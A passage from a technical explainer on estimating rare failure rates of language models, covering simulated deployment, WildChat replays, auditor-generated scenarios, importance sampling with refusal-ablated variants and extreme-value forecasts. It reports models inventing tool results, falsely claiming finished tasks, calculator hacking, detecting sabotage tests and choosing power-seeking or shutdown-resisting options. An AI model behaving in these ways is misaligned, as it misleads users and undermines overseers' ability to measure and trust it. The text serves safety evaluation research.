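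Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. The original model was GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 generated the new final turns. A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, received the shared prefix and both versions of the final turn in random order, and had to choose the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated version half the time. It chose the simulated version in only 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of the four aids, but in 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. Each aid on its own made the simulation more convincing, and the benefits appeared to add up.

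The sample included only trajectories for which OpenAI had a full record of the code. If agents fail more often in tasks with incomplete records, such as work spread across several systems, even a perfect simulation of these trajectories would underestimate the overall rate.

### Why a convincing simulation can still give the wrong rate

A discriminator's average score mostly reflects common situations, while rare failures may depend on unusual ones. Suppose a simulator is accurate except in one trajectory in 1,000, where the real tool would time out but the simulated tool works. If the model invents a result after half of those timeouts, the simulation would miss 50 failures in every 100,000 trajectories. Yet even a discriminator that spotted every such error would mistake the simulated version for the real one 49.95% of the time. With 120,000 comparisons, the standard error of that percentage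 is about 0.14 points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish it from 50%.

The discriminator may also miss real differences. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the results, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes. The researchers spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's success rate and strengthening the discriminator, which makes the test harder than one against an unprepared discriminator. But a more capable candidate model might still notice signs that GPT-5.4 missed.

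Conversely, a simulator can fail the discriminator test and still produce accurate failure rates. For example, it might format dates in an unusual way that always distinguishes it from real use but doesn't affect the model's behavior.

A more direct check is to measure the environment error, as OpenAI did for chat, by having the old model repeat its own tasks with simulated tools. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 and found rates similar to those in the original trajectories. This is better evidence than the discriminator's score because it compares the rates that the evaluator wants to estimate. But it can miss large differences in the rates of rare behaviors. With 120,000 real and 120,000 simulated trajectories, a behavior that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 real trajectories would have to occur in about 25 of every 100,000 simulated ones for the comparison to have an 80% chance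 of detecting the difference. The check also doesn't test how well the simulator works with a new model that uses the tools differently.

### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside evaluators usually can't replay a developer's private traffic, so they need another source of realistic prompts. WildChat collected a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. OpenAI had private traffic for comparison, so it could test how well WildChat's public data predicts failure rates.

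Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The failure rates estimated from these replies had a mean multiplicative error of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for forecasts from recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for choosing between two models on one behavior.

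Sheahan and Carroll added two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. They found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a prediction of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a real rate of 1 or 100 per 100,000. The predictions are still useful for separating common problems from very rare ones, because the real rates varied by a factor of about 10,000.

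The old conversations could also reveal failures specific to a new model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat and in real use, although users had written the WildChat prompts for models released years earlier. A model's habits can evidently cause a failure across many kinds of conversation, so an evaluator doesn't always need recent prompts to find it.

Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for failures related to agents than for other failures. For six such behaviors, including inventing tool results and claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report multiplicative errors about 37 times as large as for the others. A few enormous errors probably account for most of that difference, since nearly all predictions were within a factor of 11, so the 37-fold figure shouldn't be used as a typical correction factor. The lower accuracy is unsurprising,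 given that about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

WildChat's outdated mix of uses can produce a large error by itself. Suppose a model invents a source in one in 1,000 conversations that require a web search, and never in other conversations. If 2% of WildChat conversations require a search but 30% of current ones do, the rate is 2 per 100,000 in WildChat and 30 per 100,000 in current use, which is 15 times as high.

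An evaluator who knew both percentages could correct the estimate by reweighting the search conversations. However, 100,000 WildChat conversations would contain only about two of these failures, so the corrected rate would be very imprecise. Outsiders also rarely know the current mix of uses, and reweighting can't add uses missing from the old data. Developers could help by publishing what share of conversations falls into each broad type, even if they couldn't release the conversations themselves.

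It is also unclear how well WildChat predicts failures in other companies' models, since its users were talking to OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, and their ranking broadly agreed with one from Petri, an automated testing tool developed by Anthropic. But they had no private traffic from the other companies with which to check the failure rates. The judge was also an OpenAI model, and they acknowledge that it may have favored other OpenAI models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

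### Model-written scenarios and simulated users

Petri creates its test conversations from scratch. A person describes a scenario, and a language model called the auditor plays the user and supplies the tool results while the tested model responds. This lets evaluators study situations that haven't yet come up in a real product, such as an AI research assistant with a chance to sabotage safety work.

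The resulting failure rate applies to the scenarios the auditor produced from its instructions. As with red-team results, an evaluator couldn't convert it to a natural failure rate without knowing how often each type of scenario occurs in real use, even if the simulated users write convincingly.

An auditor can also search for failures when the evaluator did not intend a red-team exercise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an auditor told to look for misalignment sometimes made harmless tasks more provocative. For example, when asked to simulate research on improving a model's mathematics, it might ask the tested model to help teach another model to solve homework problems instead of explaining them. The tested model sometimes refused. To reduce this effect, the researchers removed the instruction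 to look for misalignment from some scenarios.

Petri's auditor can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, often because the tested model has refused or said it suspects a test. The failure rate then depends on which attempts count. If each of five attempts had an independent 2% chance of failure, 9.6% of scenarios would contain at least one failure, but only 2% of final attempts would fail. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last attempt, for any attempt and for the average over all attempts. None of these corresponds exactly to ordinary use, because people who rephrase a request usually do so within the same conversation.

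They also checked their simulated trajectories against real ones from the institute staff's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks in the real trajectories and had Petri's auditor recreate them, using a system prompt and tools modelled closely on Claude Code's. The tested models then saw pairs of real and simulated trajectories and had to identify the simulated one. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

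The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test, unprompted, in 17.1% of these scenarios when it could reason before replying, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The same simulated environment had been convincing for ordinary tasks, so the sabotage tasks themselves were probably a large part of the reason. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that open models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

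If a task makes a model suspect a test, its behavior in the simulation may still be representative. A model really asked to weaken a safety monitor, for example, might suspect a test then too. But suspicion caused by an obviously fake tool result would have no counterpart in real use. Souly and colleagues could separate the two kinds of suspicion by running ordinary tasks in the simulated environment, where any extra suspicion must come from the environment.

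Tasks drawn from real logs are a better starting point for estimating a natural failure rate than scenarios an auditor invents, because they preserve at least part of the mix of real use. The UK study didn't test whether the two environments also produce the same failure rates. Its automated grader flagged some possible sabotage, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm, so there were no confirmed failures to compare.

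## Estimating a rare output for a fixed prompt

Deployment simulation generates one reply per prompt, which is too few to show that a particular prompt fails once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator worried about that prompt can hold it fixed, so that only the model's random choice of words varies, and estimate its per-prompt failure probability.

Single replies can hide a great deal, as the earlier example of Llama-3.1-8B showed. Angell and colleagues found the same pattern in all five open models that they tested on their 313 harmful requests:

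| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one reply | At least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures for 10,000 replies depend heavily on the grader. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, false alarms alone would give about 63% of the requests at least one flagged reply. Its false-alarm rate on Olmo-3-7B must have been lower, at most about one in 50,000 replies, because it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests. The rate may have been higher for other models, so some of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B could be false alarms.

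### Importance sampling

If the probability of a failure is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 replies will contain only one failure on average, so plain sampling requires many replies and still gives a very rough estimate. Importance sampling draws replies from a less safe variant of the model, in which failures are common, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

Let y be a possible reply, p(y) its probability under the original model, and h(y) a label that is 1 if the reply is unsafe and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability P is the total probability of the unsafe replies:

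P = Σ p(y) × h(y)

If q(y) is the probability of the same reply under the variant, multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

This is now an average over replies from the variant. The evaluator draws n of them, gives each a weight w = p(y)/q(y), and calculates

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(y) × h(y)

Suppose the evaluator draws 500 replies from the variant and 150 are harmful. Among those 150, the average weight is 1/3,000, so the original model is far less likely than the variant to write them. The estimate is

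(150 × 1/3,000)/500 = 0.05/500 = 1 in 10,000.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the variant can produce every unsafe reply that the original can. Its precision depends on how much the weights vary. If all 150 harmful replies had a weight of exactly 1/3,000, the relative standard error would be about 7%. Plain sampling would need 2.1 million replies to match that, over 4,000 times as many as were sampled from the variant.

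False alarms are more damaging here than in plain sampling. The original model refuses almost always and the variant refuses 70% of the time, so an average refusal has a weight of about 1.4. If the grader wrongly flagged one of the 350 refusals, it would add 1.4/500 to the estimate, raising it from 1 in 10,000 to about 30 in 10,000. People can check for this by reading all 150 or so flagged replies, starting with those with the largest weights.

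### Building the less safe variant

An ideal variant would produce only unsafe replies, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal P, so a single reply would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this variant without already knowing P, so evaluators try to approximate it.

Angell and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity while it writes. They compared the model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests, took the difference as a "refusal direction", and partly removed it. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but those replies are less like the ones the original model would write.

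They kept the variant close to the original in two ways, mixing and switching. Mixing blends the two models' probabilities for each token, the word or word fragment that a model writes in one step. If the original model contributes a share α of the blend, no token's ratio p/q can exceed 1/α. In switching, the variant writes only the opening of the reply and the original model finishes it. Tokens written by the original have a ratio of one, so they don't affect the weight. If an equal blend writes the first ten tokens and the original model writes the rest, no reply can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

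To choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, they drew replies under many settings. They picked the setting that gave the highest probability to harmful replies, weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. They tuned on 10% of the requests and used the same setting for all of them. This takes little compute, but the setting may work poorly for some requests.

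### The measured saving

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. These estimates are still rough, because even with a 20-fold reduction, 500 replies are only as informative as 10,000 ordinary ones, which would contain about one failure at that rate. The reduction is far smaller than the 4,000-fold figure in the example because real weights vary. If 30% of the variant's replies were harmful, a 20-fold reduction would mean that the weights of the harmful replies had a standard deviation about 12 times their mean.

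The test was also weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with failure counts from 10,000 ordinary replies and left out requests that produced no failures. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would usually produce none and be left out. If it produced any, the count would imply a probability at least ten times too high. The comparison therefore supports the method mainly for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 or more.

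They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions that contain no harmful request, which are closer to ordinary use. Twenty questions were designed to elicit sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and twenty to elicit hallucination. In one, the user says nine-to-five schedules are outdated and asks whether the model agrees. Another is about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist.

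At every sample size, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling. It helped more with sycophancy, which was the rarer of the two behaviors in both models. The method can therefore work for failures other than answering harmful requests, but these tests used leading questions. Angell and colleagues explain that a typical safe prompt was too unlikely to produce either behavior for them to check the estimate by counting.

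### Long replies and missed failures

A reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences between the two models build up as the reply gets longer. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 50 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √50, or about 1.4. Over 500 tokens, it is about 4.5, so a reply one standard deviation above the median has about 90 times the median weight, and a few replies can determine the whole estimate.

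Evaluators can check for this with the effective sample size, calculated from the weights of the unsafe replies:

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw²

The effective sample size of 150 harmful replies is 150 if their weights are equal, but only about 4 if one reply carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally. In the example with varying token ratios, 150 harmful replies of 50 tokens would have an effective sample size of about 20. If the replies were 500 tokens long, one or two of them would usually account for almost the entire estimate.

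A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't show that the estimate is right, because it doesn't account for failures that never appeared in the sample. Suppose the original model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies. In five it gives blunt harmful instructions, and in the other five it hides the same instructions in a story. Steering raises the blunt answers to 30% of the variant's replies, but the stories appear in only 1 in 100,000.

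A sample of 500 replies has a 99.5% chance of containing no harmful story. In that case, the evaluator sees about 150 blunt answers with nearly equal weights, so the effective sample size is about 150, and the estimate is 5 in 100,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of samples, a story with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but a single sample will almost certainly give one that is too low.

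Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. If r is the share of the variant's replies that are unsafe and C is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the mean, the variance of the estimate from n replies is

(P²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + C²/r]

Making the variant less safe raises r and so reduces the first term. But if r rises because the variant keeps producing the same few kinds of failure, C rises too. In the invented case, r is reasonably high at 0.3 and the true value of C is about 87, but an estimate of C from a typical sample would be close to zero.

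This makes extremely low estimates hard to interpret. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. Phi-4 may be that safe on this question, or its steered variant may have written only harmful answers that Phi-4 would never give and missed the ones it sometimes would. Checking the estimate by plain sampling would take trillions of replies.

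### Tests against known probabilities

To find out how often such errors occur, researchers need failures whose probabilities they already know. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, created a set by sampling 50 million replies from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 WildChat prompts, a billion replies in total. They limited each reply to 50 tokens and chose behaviors that a simple text search could detect, such as swearing, switching to Chinese characters or mentioning goblins. Across the 21 resulting tasks, the probability of the behavior ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

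They then tested many ways of building a variant of the model that shows the behavior often and in the same forms as the original. No method both took little compute and preserved those forms. Steering failed to raise the behavior's rate to 10% on 9 of the 21 tasks. Whether it succeeded depended more on the kind of behavior than on how rare the behavior was. In a wider set of 108 tasks from the same data, steering always reached 10% for swearing and Chinese characters and never did for goblins. Steering may have worked well for Angell and colleagues because refusing a harmful request is a general tendency that a single adjustment can weaken.

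Xun and colleagues also used the variants to estimate the known probabilities. Even the better variants made by choosing among system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation, gave estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Most of the large errors were underestimates, as in the invented case of the harmful stories. The number of replies needed for an accurate estimate is roughly

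e^D/r

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the variant's unsafe replies depart from the original model's. With r at 0.3, a D of 5 requires about 500 replies and a D of 10 about 73,000. D adds up over the tokens of a reply, so doubling the length at the same mismatch per token would be enough to cause that increase. When Xun and colleagues moved on to replies of up to 2,048 tokens and behaviors that only a language model could judge, every method did worse.

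The most accurate variant fine-tuned the model on real examples of the behavior. With about 4 million model runs per task, its estimates were wrong by a factor of about four on average. But collecting the examples had already produced 1,221 failures on the median task. Dividing that count by the number of replies sampled would have given the rate with a relative standard error of about 3%, so the variant wasn't needed to estimate the rate. It could still be useful for generating more examples to study.

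However, one of their findings supports Angell and colleagues' design. When they blended a variant with the original model and had the original finish the reply, the unsafe replies became more like the original's for every method they tried this on.

Steering and fine-tuning both rely on examples of the failure, which the evaluator may not have. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the variant on a related signal that is easier to measure. For instance, to study an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, they suggest rewarding any attempt to issue a delete command. Many of those attempts would be harmless, which wastes samples but does little damage to the estimate. A signal that missed some kinds of harmful deletion would be much worse, because the variant would rarely produce them. During training, they use the effective sample size to decide how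 strongly to constrain the variant.

They tested this on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2 Small, 128 replies from the trained variant gave estimates usually within a factor of about 16. Plain sampling would find nothing with 128 replies. But many of the events were as simple as a particular token appearing, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters. A harmful answer can take many more forms, so it is harder for a variant to cover them all.

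### Extrapolating along a path between two models

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) introduces a method called Logit Path Extrapolation. Without using weights, it measures how the failure rate falls as an unsafe variant of the model gradually changes into the original, then extrapolates the trend to estimate the original's failure rate.

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. Pernice and Aranguri blend the scores of the two models:

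blended logit = α × original + (1 − α) × variant

At α = 0 the blend is the variant, and at α = 1 it is the original model. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten replies at each step, until at least half are harmful.
2. Move back towards the original, drawing up to 100 replies at each step, until a step has no harmful replies.
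3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate, using only rates below 50%, and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the failure rate is 32% at α = 0.55, 10% at 0.60, 3.2% at 0.65 and 1% at 0.70. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.1 increase in α, so it should fall another thousandfold between 0.70 and 1, to 1 in 100,000. The evaluator would have drawn about 700 replies, while plain sampling would need a million to find ten failures.

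Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the refusal direction removed. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. They used the estimates to pick out the requests it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Plain sampling needed up to 30 times as many replies to separate these requests from the rest equally well.

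That result measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their rates, because the ranking would be just as good if every estimate were ten times too low. The method also outperformed importance sampling. However, that comparison used the unsafe version directly, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues relied on, so it doesn't show that extrapolation would beat well-tuned importance sampling.

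The straight line is only an empirical pattern, as Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge, and the mathematics of the blend gives no reason to expect one. For any single reply, the logarithm of its probability either follows a straight line or bends downwards as α increases. Summing over many replies adds an upward bend, because the replies that dominate near the variant may not be the ones that dominate near the original. The two effects might roughly cancel, but need not. In the worked example, if the decline were 30% shallower beyond α = 0.70 than before it, the true rate would be eight times the estimate, and the measured points would not reveal the error.

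The method also shares a weakness with importance sampling. In the harmful stories example, a line fitted where blunt answers were common would follow the decline in blunt answers and miss the stories. More samples would eventually correct the importance sampling estimate, but more replies along the path would only make the wrong line more precise. This method has no weights to multiply, though, so long replies cause no special difficulty. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to any test with a pass or fail result, including conversations with several turns, but their experiment covered only single requests.

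### Searching with the original model alone

Other methods don't need an unsafe variant. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique that chemists and physicists use to study rare molecular changes. The adapted method builds a Markov chain, a sequence in which each reply is a revision of the one before.

The evaluator needs a numerical score that rises as a reply gets closer to the behavior of interest. At each step, the program cuts the current reply at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts the new reply with probability

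min(1, e^(b × (new score − old score)))

where b is the strength of the bias towards high scores. With b = 2, the program always accepts a revision that raises the score by one, and accepts a revision that lowers it by one about 14% of the time. The chain therefore drifts towards unusual replies but still favors those that the model finds likely, because the model writes every ending itself.

Dorman and colleagues ran chains at several strengths of bias and combined them to recover the original probabilities. Roughly speaking, ordinary samples might show that one reply in 1,000 scores above 8, and a biased chain, after correction, might show that one in 1,000 of those replies scores above 12. The probability that a reply scores above 12 is then one in a million, although no sample needed to contain a million replies.

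*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* estimates how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes simple stories for children, would continue a story about a rhinoceros with text that is very hard to read. It measures difficulty with a readability formula based on the length of words and sentences. According to the conference's lay summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to study some with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion.

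The chain also showed what these texts looked like. The formula rated many of them hard to read when they weren't. In one, a character's name repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the formula treated it as an extremely long word. An evaluator who saw only the estimated rate might have thought the model sometimes wrote dense academic prose.

No one can check the smallest probabilities by direct sampling. For some of the rarest scores, doubling the length of the chains changed the estimate by nearly its full value, and Dorman and colleagues claim only that those estimates are likely to be the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, tested the approach on events with known probabilities, and it produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the small revisions, which make it hard for a chain to reach an isolated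 group of unsafe replies.

The need for a graded score seriously limits safety work. If the score shows only whether an agent deleted the user's files, nearly every revision of a safe reply is also safe and gets the same score, so the score can't guide the chain toward a failure. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoothly varying measure that correlates with the failure, but someone has to devise one for each behavior.

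Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead use the model's internal activity to guide sampling. Their method starts many replies at once and pauses them at intervals to sort them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies some and drops others so that more of the computation goes to the replies that seem more likely to fail.

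Suppose there are 100 unfinished replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and five look suspicious after 20 tokens. The program replaces those five with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.05, so each copy has a weight of 0.001. It keeps 50 of the other replies, which share the remaining 0.95. The copies then continue independently. If two copies end in failure and no other reply does, the estimate is 2 × 0.001, or 0.2%. A plain sample of 100 replies could not produce an estimate between zero and 1%.

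Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program sorts the replies, so a poor signal makes the estimate more variable but not biased. They also note that an evaluator can reuse the same replies after changing the definition of failure, whereas a variant steered towards one kind of failure may rarely produce another. The method offers little help if a reply looks normal until it goes wrong.

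### Applying the methods to ordinary use

Most of these methods require more access than an outside evaluator has to a commercial model. Steering, retraining and reading internal activity require the model's weights, the numbers that define it (unrelated to the weights in importance sampling). Logit Path Extrapolation requires both models' scores for every candidate token. Dorman and colleagues' chain requires only the text of the replies, so an outsider could run it on a commercial product if the interface let them restart a reply from the middle. But this would be expensive, because their experiment generated about 400 million tokens for a single prompt and score.

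Developers have the necessary access, but the published tests were run under conditions very different from those of their products. Most used open models with at most a few billion parameters and single replies, often of 50 or 100 tokens. Xun and colleagues tried prompting and steering on models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, and found that the unsafe replies of the resulting variants were still very different from the original model's. A current model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and an importance weight has to cover all of them, even if the grader reads only the answer. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to whole conversations, but it multiplies the weights across every turn and needs a realistic simulation of the user.

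The prompts are unrepresentative too. Researchers chose harmful requests and leading questions largely because the models failed on them often enough to check the estimates, so the reported accuracy and savings might not carry over to everyday requests, where failures are much rarer.

To estimate a natural failure rate, an evaluator could draw prompts from real traffic, have the variant write one reply to each, and average the weighted results. Angell and colleagues leave a similar study of everyday prompts to future work. The benefit would depend on where the failures come from. In the earlier example of ordinary advice requests, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a dangerous reply, a 20-fold reduction would cut the number of replies needed from a million to 50,000. In the example of the odd medical form, the original model already fails nine times in ten when the form appears. A less safe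 variant would barely raise that rate, and the evaluator would still need about 90,000 real messages, on average, to find one form.

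## Estimating rare failures across many prompts

The odd medical form makes up one message in 90,000, so a test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. If the test misses it, sampling more replies to the same 1,000 prompts won't help. Evaluators can instead extrapolate from the riskiest prompts they have tested, or move step by step towards riskier prompts while keeping track of how unusual those prompts are. Both estimates depend on which prompts the evaluators count as typical.

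### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic, measure the per-prompt failure probabilities of a set of test prompts and use the highest ones to forecast what a much larger set of prompts would contain. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw test prompts from the distribution expected in use and estimate the failure probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
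3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each one to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The score rises with p and can take any value, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between zero and one. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight at the top end.

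Suppose a test shows that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. A line through those two points gives the last two rows of this table:

| Share of prompts | Score | Failure probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.65 | 0.0056 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 0.02 |

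Small measurement errors grow as the line is extended. If the evaluator had measured 0.0005 instead of 0.001 in the second row, the last forecast would be about 0.006, and a measurement of 0.002 would have made it about 0.06. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line less sensitive to these errors, but the highest point still comes from a single prompt.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n prompts, which they estimate as the failure probability that 1 in n prompts exceeds. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability is above a threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each of n prompts.

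Aggregate risk is the measure most closely related to the natural failure rate, because it depends on all the prompts, not just the worst. In the example, averaging p along the line gives about 5.4 failures per million replies from the riskiest 1% of prompts. More than half of those failures would come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts would contain only one of these on average. Over 100,000 replies, the chance of one or more failures would be at least 42%, although even the worst prompt would probably fail only about once in 50 attempts.

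### Tests of the forecasts

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made these forecasts for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

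The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. Having fewer underestimates is an advantage because they are the more dangerous mistake before a release.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which is much worse than the 72% suggests. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. An evaluator with only one forecast couldn't tell whether it was among that 28%.

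The other two quantities were somewhat easier to forecast. Forecasts of behavior frequency were wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the bell curve. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 requests were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the bell curve.

Sampling enough replies to measure a tiny p for every prompt would have taken too much computation, so for these tests the researchers chose one harmful sentence for each substance and calculated its exact probability from the model's token probabilities. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of a key word within that sentence. A model could give the same instructions in many other words, which this method would not count.

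They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 replies to each prompt and searching them for a key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But with so few replies, an evaluator can measure only probabilities of roughly 1% or more, so the errors could hardly have been as large as those in the main test.

Sampling too few replies can also create a false trend. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator draws 100 replies to each. About 100 prompts will show one failure and appear to have a p of 1%. The ten highest scores will all come from sampling noise, and the fitted line will be meaningless. To avoid this, the evaluator can draw fresh replies to the prompts that look riskiest and fit the line to only those replies.

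Jones and colleagues also tested prompts that weren't designed to cause harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities and jobs, such as health adviser or sales assistant. Under each one, the model being tested answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as gaining power or resisting a shutdown. The researchers asked how likely the model was to choose that option under the worst system prompt.

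The line's forecasts differed from the true probability by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Forecasts matter most when no tested system prompt has yet made the misaligned option more likely than the alternative. In those cases the line was only slightly better, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The line was far better at forecasting the share of system prompts that would make the model choose the misaligned option. Its forecasts of that share were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

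This test is closer to ordinary use than the requests for weapons, but a language model wrote both the system prompts and the questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests did. Jones and colleagues argue, correctly, that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but a line that is straight over three powers of ten may bend over the next three. In a related experiment on choosing between two models to write attacks, their forecasts tended to be a little too high, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

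### New wordings and new kinds of prompt

Angell and colleagues point out that their importance sampling could replace the single harmful sentence. They used it to measure p for 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests (7,725 prompts). They then used 30% of the prompts to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%.

If F is the share of tested prompts with a failure probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is

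1 − Fⁿ

Angell and colleagues found that such predictions closely matched the results in the larger group.

However, they divided the prompts at random, so nearly every request had some rewordings in each group. The test therefore shows that an evaluator can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but not that the method works for new subjects. The second group was also only 2.3 times as large as the first. If no test prompt exceeds the threshold, F is one and the formula gives a risk of zero, unless the evaluator extrapolates as Jones and colleagues do.

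Extrapolation works only if the dangerous prompts are extreme versions of prompts in the test. The rewordings may well be, since their failure probabilities range from tiny to large, but the odd medical form is not. In a test without such a form, the ten highest scores might come from slightly ambiguous medical questions, and a line through them would not account for a layout that makes the model fail nine times in ten. A test of 1,000 prompts that happened to include the form would overstate the risk, because such forms would appear to be 90 times as common as they are.

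### Low-probability estimation

Other researchers begin with a formal input distribution, a rule that gives the exact probability of every possible input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often an input drawn from such a distribution would make a small model produce a particular token. The model always chose its most likely next token, so each input either always or never produced the target token, and the target was rare only because inputs that produced it were rarely drawn.

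They compared two approaches. The first was importance sampling, with the altered distribution and the weights applied to inputs instead of replies.

Suppose each input is a string of independently drawn tokens, and the target appears only when the string starts with two particular tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The true probability is 1 in 100 million. The evaluator raises the probability of each of the two tokens to 1 in 10, so that one input in 100 produces the target. Each of those inputs has a weight of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If ten of 1,000 inputs produce the target, the estimate is

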